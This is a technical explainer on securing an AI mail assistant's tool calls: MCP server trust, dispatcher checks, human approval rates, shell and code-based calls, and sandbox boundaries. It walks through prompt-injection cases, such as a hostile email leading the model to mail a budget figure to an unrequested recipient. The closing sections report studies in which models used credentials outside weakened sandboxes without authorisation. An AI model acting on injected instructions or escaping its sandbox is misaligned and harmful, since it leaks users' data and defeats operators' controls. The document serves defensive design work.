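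Chen and colleagues propose comparing behaviour instead. The operator records a tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval, repeats a random selection of the tests later, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In an experiment with 16 tasks and tampered tools, this reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 to 9. The agents' task scores did not change, so an operator watching only those scores would not have noticed the tampering. The method suits `search_mail` better than `send_mail`, because every test of `send_mail` would send a message. It also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while copying the data elsewhere.

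With a remote server, the company cannot pin the code, so its main protection is limiting the server's credentials. A server with full access to the mailbox can send mail without a call from the model, so no check in the dispatcher would stop it. The company could give the vendor a credential that only allows reading mail, and send mail from its own code. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar arrangement at GitHub, which runs the MCP server for its automated workflows in read-only mode, sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a gateway to limit which tools an agent can see.

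Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has also required clients to name the server they want an access token for, to prevent a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another. This requirement protects the company's other services but doesn't limit what the mail vendor may do with its own token.

### Human approval is a recommendation

The specification writes binding requirements as MUST and recommendations as SHOULD. For tools, the 2026 revision divides them like this:

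| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Server | validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | list tools in a stable order |
| Client or host | treat labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted | let a person deny calls, confirm sensitive operations, show arguments before sending, check results, keep a log |

An operator can therefore run the mail assistant overnight with nobody approving its messages and still comply with MCP. The front page of the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) does say that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. It also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce principles like this one.

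When a company does ask for approval, the recommendation to show the arguments matters most. An employee who sees the recipient and the text can notice the auditor's address, which a prompt that reads only "Allow send_mail?" would hide.

A server can also request confirmation during a call. It returns a request for input instead of a result, and the client shows the request to the user, then repeats the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before its tools run a query that would delete data. This is a useful addition if the server is trustworthy, but it can't replace the operator's own approval step because the server controls when these requests are sent.

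### Why a "read-only" label is not proof

MCP defines four optional labels for a tool's behaviour. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with the outside world. A missing label defaults to the riskier answer. A client might use these labels to run a read-only tool without confirmation but require it for a destructive one.

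The server's author writes the labels on its tools, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers warn that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Skipping confirmation for a tool labeled read-only is safe only if the operator already trusts the server, for instance because the operator's staff wrote it. For operators who need a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access.

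Even an accurate label doesn't cover all of a tool's risks. `read_mail` changes nothing in the mailbox, but it brings strangers' text into the prompt. The maintainers point to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The mail assistant has all three when it can use both `read_mail` and `send_mail`. Neither tool's label indicates this combination, so the company has to assess the tools together.

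### Whether models learn MCP in training

Developers sometimes say that models now have MCP trained into them. That could mean that training used many tools from MCP servers, taught the model the protocol's messages, or taught it about particular popular servers. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Some models have been trained on many MCP tools. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, describes one example. Its developers collected every server listed in Smithery, an MCP registry, and kept those that an agent could use without a private key or an enterprise purchase. They tried each tool with realistic inputs and discarded any that returned errors. During training, the models worked with the real tools' definitions, but a language model simulated the tools' answers.

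Researchers have built similar data for others to use. For *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) gathered 11,536 tools from 1,166 servers and produced 68,733 pairs of instructions and matching function calls. *TOUCAN* (2025) offers 1.5 million examples from real MCP environments. *MUA-RL* (2025) used real MCP servers to execute some of the calls when generating its training data, which avoided the need to design and simulate those tools.

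None of this shows that models learned the protocol's messages. MCP-Flow's pairs end in the same kind of function call a model writes in any function-calling system, and the client can turn that call into a `tools/call` message. A model's general training data may have included the specification and plenty of MCP code, which would help it program a server, but it doesn't need that knowledge to use one.

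These sources give no evidence that models are already familiar with particular servers. Practice with a server's tools during training could create that familiarity, much as Ronacher suspects that practice in Claude Code shaped how Claude edits files. The performance drop in MCPEvol-Bench doesn't settle the question, because a changed tool can be harder to use even for a model that wasn't trained on the original. A better test would change each tool's name and description but keep its function and schema, for both popular and obscure servers. If scores fell much further for the popular ones, the models had probably learned those tools in training.

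These works also don't describe how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains its closed models, so they don't show what those models learned from MCP. The mail assistant calls for further caution because K2-Horizon's selection favoured servers that need no private key, and a company mailbox nearly always needs credentials. An operator that renames a vendor's tools or rewrites their descriptions should measure the effect on its own tasks.

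### MCP tools and command-line tools

Some developers give their agents a command line instead of MCP tools, since a model can run many existing programs that way. The main difference for an operator is that a shell command is harder to check before it runs. With an MCP call to `send_mail`, a gateway can block the tool by name, and the dispatcher can check the address, which is a separate argument, against a list. A shell command is a single string that can start several programs, read a file and send its contents elsewhere. A check for forbidden words will miss many ways of writing the same action.

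An operator can restrict a shell by running it in a container that has no mail credentials and can reach only approved network addresses. These limits apply no matter how the model writes a command. An MCP server running on the operator's machine needs the same limits, because its code may do more than its tool definitions describe.

MCP also gives little protection if one of the tools is a shell. The maintainers' March post points out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestrained shell access leak data, whether the shell comes through MCP or with the host. A server that offers `run_command` with one text field produces tidy logs of every call, but the operator still has to work out what each command would do.

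## Checking a call before it runs

The dispatcher receives a tool's name and arguments whether the call was written in free text, generated in strict mode or forced. It can therefore apply the same checks, such as a test of the recipient's domain, regardless of the model, format or API setting that produced the call. A complete dispatcher makes several checks in a fixed order and runs the tool only if the call passes them all.

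### The checks in order

For `send_mail`, the company's dispatcher might work like this:

```
dispatch(call, user, task):
    if call.name is not in TOOLS:
        refuse "unknown tool"
    if call.input breaks the schema or has extra fields:
        refuse "invalid arguments"

    # from here on, the steps are specific to send_mail
    to, body = call.input.to, call.input.body
    if user may not send mail, or to is not in task.recipients:
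        refuse "recipient not permitted for this task"
    if body is over 5,000 characters, or user has sent 10 messages today:
        refuse "limit reached"
    if user does not confirm this exact recipient and body:
        refuse "not confirmed"

    result = send(to, body, credential = INTERNAL_MAIL_ONLY)
    log(user, task, call, result)
    return result
```

Here `refuse` logs the call, returns the reason to the model as an error and ends the procedure.

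The first two checks repeat what strict mode does, but they still work if the provider's enforcement is off or the output stops early. The third check needs `user`, which comes from the employee's login, and `task`, which comes from the employee's request. The model must not supply either value, because a hostile email could cause it to claim someone else's rights.

A rate limit can fail when one response contains several calls. Suppose the employee has sent nine messages today and the model writes calls for three more in one response. If the dispatcher handles them in parallel, it may check each one against a count of nine and let all three through. The dispatcher has to check and raise the count in a single step for each call, before it checks the next one.

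Confirmation comes after the automatic checks so that employees see only messages the system could send. The dispatcher must send exactly the text the employee saw. If the model rewrites the body after the employee clicks "yes", the new version needs a new confirmation.

The credential in the send step works only for internal mail, so the mail server would reject an outside address even if a bug in the dispatcher let one through. The model never receives this credential. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about its own products, that no user, attacker or inventive model can extract credentials from an agent's sandbox if they never enter it.

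The log helps the company find which part of the system failed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's research agent. Users reported that it missed information that was easy to find, but the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools. They located the failures only after adding a trace of each run.

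### A valid call without permission

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to tell Dana the March budget. The scaffold finds one Dana in the staff directory and puts her address in `task.recipients`. The assistant then reads a message claiming that Lee needs the figure too, and the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "input": {
    "to": "lee@corp.example",
    "body": "The March budget is 48,000 euros."
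  }
}
```

This call passes the first two checks. The tool exists, both fields contain strings, and Lee's address would be on a schema's list of permitted staff. It fails the third check because the employee asked for a message only to Dana.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, call such a rule a task-level policy. For a user's task *u*, the policy *S*ᵤ allows the set of outputs *C*(*S*ᵤ, *c*), where the context *c* includes everything the tools have returned. The policy must come from the operator's fixed rules or the user's trusted request, isolated from text an attacker may have written. So in the mail assistant, the scaffold should decide the recipients before it calls `read_mail`.

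Cardei and colleagues enforce their policies while a diffusion language model is generating the call, whereas a dispatcher enforces them afterwards. In their tests, even attacks designed around the defence never succeeded when the policy was correct. When a language model inferred the policy from the user's request, the protection depended on how accurate the inference was. A dispatcher has the same weakness. If the employee writes "tell everyone on the budget thread", the scaffold can find the names only in the mailbox, where a stranger may have added one. The company could show the employee the full list of names before adding it to the policy.

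### When a bad call gets through

A call can pass every check and still do harm, for instance by giving the right Dana the wrong figure. Validating a call, enforcing authority and recovering from its effects are therefore separate jobs. Ge and colleagues, who surveyed 355 papers on building agent software, argue that developers have to diagnose and recover from failures as well as specify and test the limits of an agent's behaviour. They found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from sustained use, so an operator shouldn't assume that a published method will keep working in production.

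Whether the company can undo a call depends on the action. It can restore an edited draft from a backup, but it can't take back an email that Dana has read. It could hold each message in an outbox for a minute to give the employee time to cancel it.

If the connection drops after the mail server has accepted a message but before the dispatcher receives the reply, the dispatcher can't tell whether the message went out, and a retry may send it twice. An identifier on each message prevents this if the mail server checks it for duplicates. The identifier has to stay the same on a retry, so the dispatcher should create it rather than the model, which may write a new call with different wording.

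### Whether people read approval prompts

In the mail assistant, only the employee is likely to notice a wrong figure, so confirmation is valuable, but it works only if the employee reads the message. The best evidence on whether people read what they approve comes from coding agents, which ask for approval many times a day.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reported in May that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

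In an experiment reported in the August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

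The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they risked nothing of their own. Developers might take more care on their own machines, although they would also be busy with real work. People's own reports are more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. But one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

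Anthropic used its experiment to support replacing most approval prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped six that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total only to 943.

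Anthropic has an interest in these results, since auto mode makes its product more convenient. It also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack each agent through hostile text in tool results. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but auto mode had little to improve, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with a mode called Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds.

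A classifier therefore belongs after the dispatcher's fixed rules and can't replace them. In Claude Code, most permission rules take effect before the classifier runs. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A similar limit would help the mail assistant, because a model that receives "recipient not permitted" may otherwise try one address after another.

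The company can also ask its employees for approval less often. Searching and reading could run without a prompt, which would fit the finding in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable with read-only permissions. That would leave one prompt per task, showing the recipient and the full text. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected plans because they disliked the approach rather than because it was dangerous, but the difference suggests that they look at plans.

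### Tools on the provider's servers

The dispatcher usually can't stop a call to a tool that runs on the provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web retrieval, so the operator has to set the tool's limits in advance. An administrator's list of permitted domains for web retrieval applies to the whole organisation, so the same domains are allowed for a task that needs the web and for one that involves a confidential budget.

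In 2025, OpenAI's API let operators check calls to remote MCP servers, which OpenAI's systems contact on the operator's behalf. By default, the API paused before each call and returned an approval request containing the tool's name and arguments. It contacted the server only after the operator's program answered. Operators could turn this off for all tools or for named ones. Anthropic's connector for remote MCP servers at that time let operators choose which tools to enable but did not pause before each call.

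The company's program can run the same checks on an approval request as on any other call, including the comparison with `task.recipients`, and ask the employee only if those checks pass. The company would save time by turning approval off for `search_mail`, but doing so for `send_mail` would remove its last chance to stop a message.

### Shell commands

Giving the agent a shell weakens the checks even when every call reaches the dispatcher, because a shell command has no separate recipient field for the permission check to compare with the task.

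Reading the command may not reveal what it will do either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so an employee can approve it without seeing that code. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper examines about agents working with files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command whose effects on files were unclear.

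Permission rules for shells have the same problem. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. In June 2026, 5% of its active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell can. Auto mode ignores these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

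An operator who knows which actions an agent needs can replace the shell with separate tools for those actions. The mail assistant doesn't need to run `python3`, but an agent that writes software does, so its operator has to control the effects of a command instead of its text.

### Calls written as code

Some agents write all their calls as code. The model produces a short program, usually in Python, in which each tool is an ordinary function. The mail assistant might write:

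```python
figure = find_budget(search_mail("March budget"))
for person in staff_directory():
    send_mail(to=person.address,
              body=f"The March budget is {figure} euros.")
```

Here `find_budget` stands for a few lines that extract the number. At a company with 300 employees, running this one output would send 300 messages. A dispatcher that receives only the program has one call to check, made to a tool such as `run_code` with a valid string as its argument.

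This method is appealing because it is efficient. A program can pass one tool's result to the next, or repeat an action many times, without another request to the model. Xingyao Wang and colleagues argued for it in 2024 with CodeAct. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using CodeAct succeeded up to 20% more often on tasks with several tools and needed 30% fewer turns.

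Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested whether this advantage holds for newer models. They ran 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a later version of the function-calling benchmark. With JSON calls, the models received the tool descriptions through the API as usual. With code, the prompt contained a Python module with one function per tool, and the model wrote one script that called these functions. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments.

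| Test | JSON calls (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Average of all 14 models | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Average without GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 78.0 | 82.3 |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini pulled its average below JSON's. These three often wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, so Python rejected any program longer than one line. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. That fits the Claude and GPT-5.6 models but not GPT-5.4-mini, which came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, both of which did better with code than with JSON. An operator therefore has to test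 the particular model it plans to use.

Code had the clearest advantage over JSON when a task needed many similar calls. GPT-5 made every required call in 71.9% of these tasks with JSON and 96.9% with code. Claude Sonnet 5 handled up to 70 JSON calls in one response without a mistake, but its accuracy dropped to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code it made all 100, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed 100 calls with JSON, so the limit doesn't apply to every model. Code also became cheaper than JSON above about 26 calls.

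On tasks in which one call depends on another, six models did better with code, seven did better with JSON, and one scored the same with both. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. Most models finished faster with code, typically in about half the time.

When Patel and colleagues added unrelated tools to bring the total to 128, the average score fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 with code. They present this as a strength of code, but code had started much lower and still trailed JSON with 128 tools, at 78.1% to 81.3%. Each test had only 31 tasks, so a three-point gap is weak evidence in either direction.

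All of these numbers measure whether a model writes the right calls, not whether it completes a task. The benchmark's functions only return their arguments. In one task, a model has to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the first function, but then calculated the circumference itself and passed its own number to the second. In the mail assistant, the equivalent would be a script that searches the mailbox and then sends Dana a figure the model made up. The scoring also ignores punctuation, so it wouldn't detect a missing dot in an email address. The benchmark can therefore miss the invented values and wrong recipients that concern an operator.

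### Where the operator can still intervene in code

The dispatcher can't reliably predict what a program will do by reading it, but it can check each tool call while the program runs. Patel and colleagues' published examples show where. The body of a tool's function is a single line that passes the tool's name and arguments to another piece of software. For `send_mail`, it would look like this:

```python
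def send_mail(to: str, body: str) -> dict:
    return rpc.call("send_mail", to=to, body=body)
```

If `rpc.call` leads to a dispatcher outside the sandbox, the dispatcher receives each of the 300 messages as a separate call and can apply every check to it. If `task.recipients` contained only Dana, it would refuse 299 of them. The check on arguments also matters more than it did with JSON, because strict mode can ensure that the program arrives as a string but doesn't check the values inside it against the `send_mail` schema.

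Some of the checks need to change. If the employee does want to write to all 300 colleagues, asking for approval 300 times would be useless. The dispatcher could collect the calls, show the employee the text with one list of recipients, and send the messages after a single approval. A program can also fail partway, say after 120 messages, and running it again would send those 120 people a second copy unless the dispatcher recognises the messages it has already sent.

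The checks and credentials must stay outside the sandbox because the model's program can change anything inside it. The program could replace the function above with its own version, or bypass it by connecting directly to a mail server. The dispatcher's checks are therefore effective only if the sandbox blocks every route to the outside except the one to the dispatcher.

### What happens when the sandbox leaks

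In November 2026, Anthropic published a test of what its models do when that boundary has a flaw. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives further details. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The helpful item might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts added pressure, such as urgency, but none told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside. A second, hardened sandbox around the first kept the test from affecting real systems.

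Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 3.1% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. Siren also counts attempts to reach outside and, more narrowly, uses of outside resources without reasonable authorisation. Pogorelec's figures probably belong between these two:

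| What the model did | Claude Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Reached or tried to reach outside | – | 21–32% |
| Used credentials or files from outside | 39% | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Used outside resources without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | 0.6–1.6% |

The newer models still looked outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but seldom used what they found. Anthropic doesn't know exactly why they improved, but thinks training on examples involving boundaries may have helped. It also warns that the rates come from tempting scenarios and don't measure the risk in ordinary use.

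With the same leaky sandbox, an operator would have had very different protection depending on which model it ran. Even the lowest figure is high for something relied on as a permission. If an agent met 100 openings like these and had an independent 3.1% chance of using each, it would have about a 96% chance of using at least one.

Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Combining these instructions with auto mode and a tool for reporting flaws reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Claude Mythos 5. These results are good reasons to tell an agent its limits. But the hole in the sandbox was still there in every run, and an instruction can't stop a program that the model has already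 written and started.

A limit stated in the prompt can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so these cases differ from a normal deployment. Still, the false statement may have made matters worse, because a model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to hold back.

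The company should therefore test the boundary itself before it lets the assistant run code. A short script run inside the sandbox can try to open an outside web page, connect directly to the mail server and read another employee's file. All three attempts should fail. The company should rerun the script after every configuration change, because a change could open the sandbox while the model's prompt still describes it as closed.
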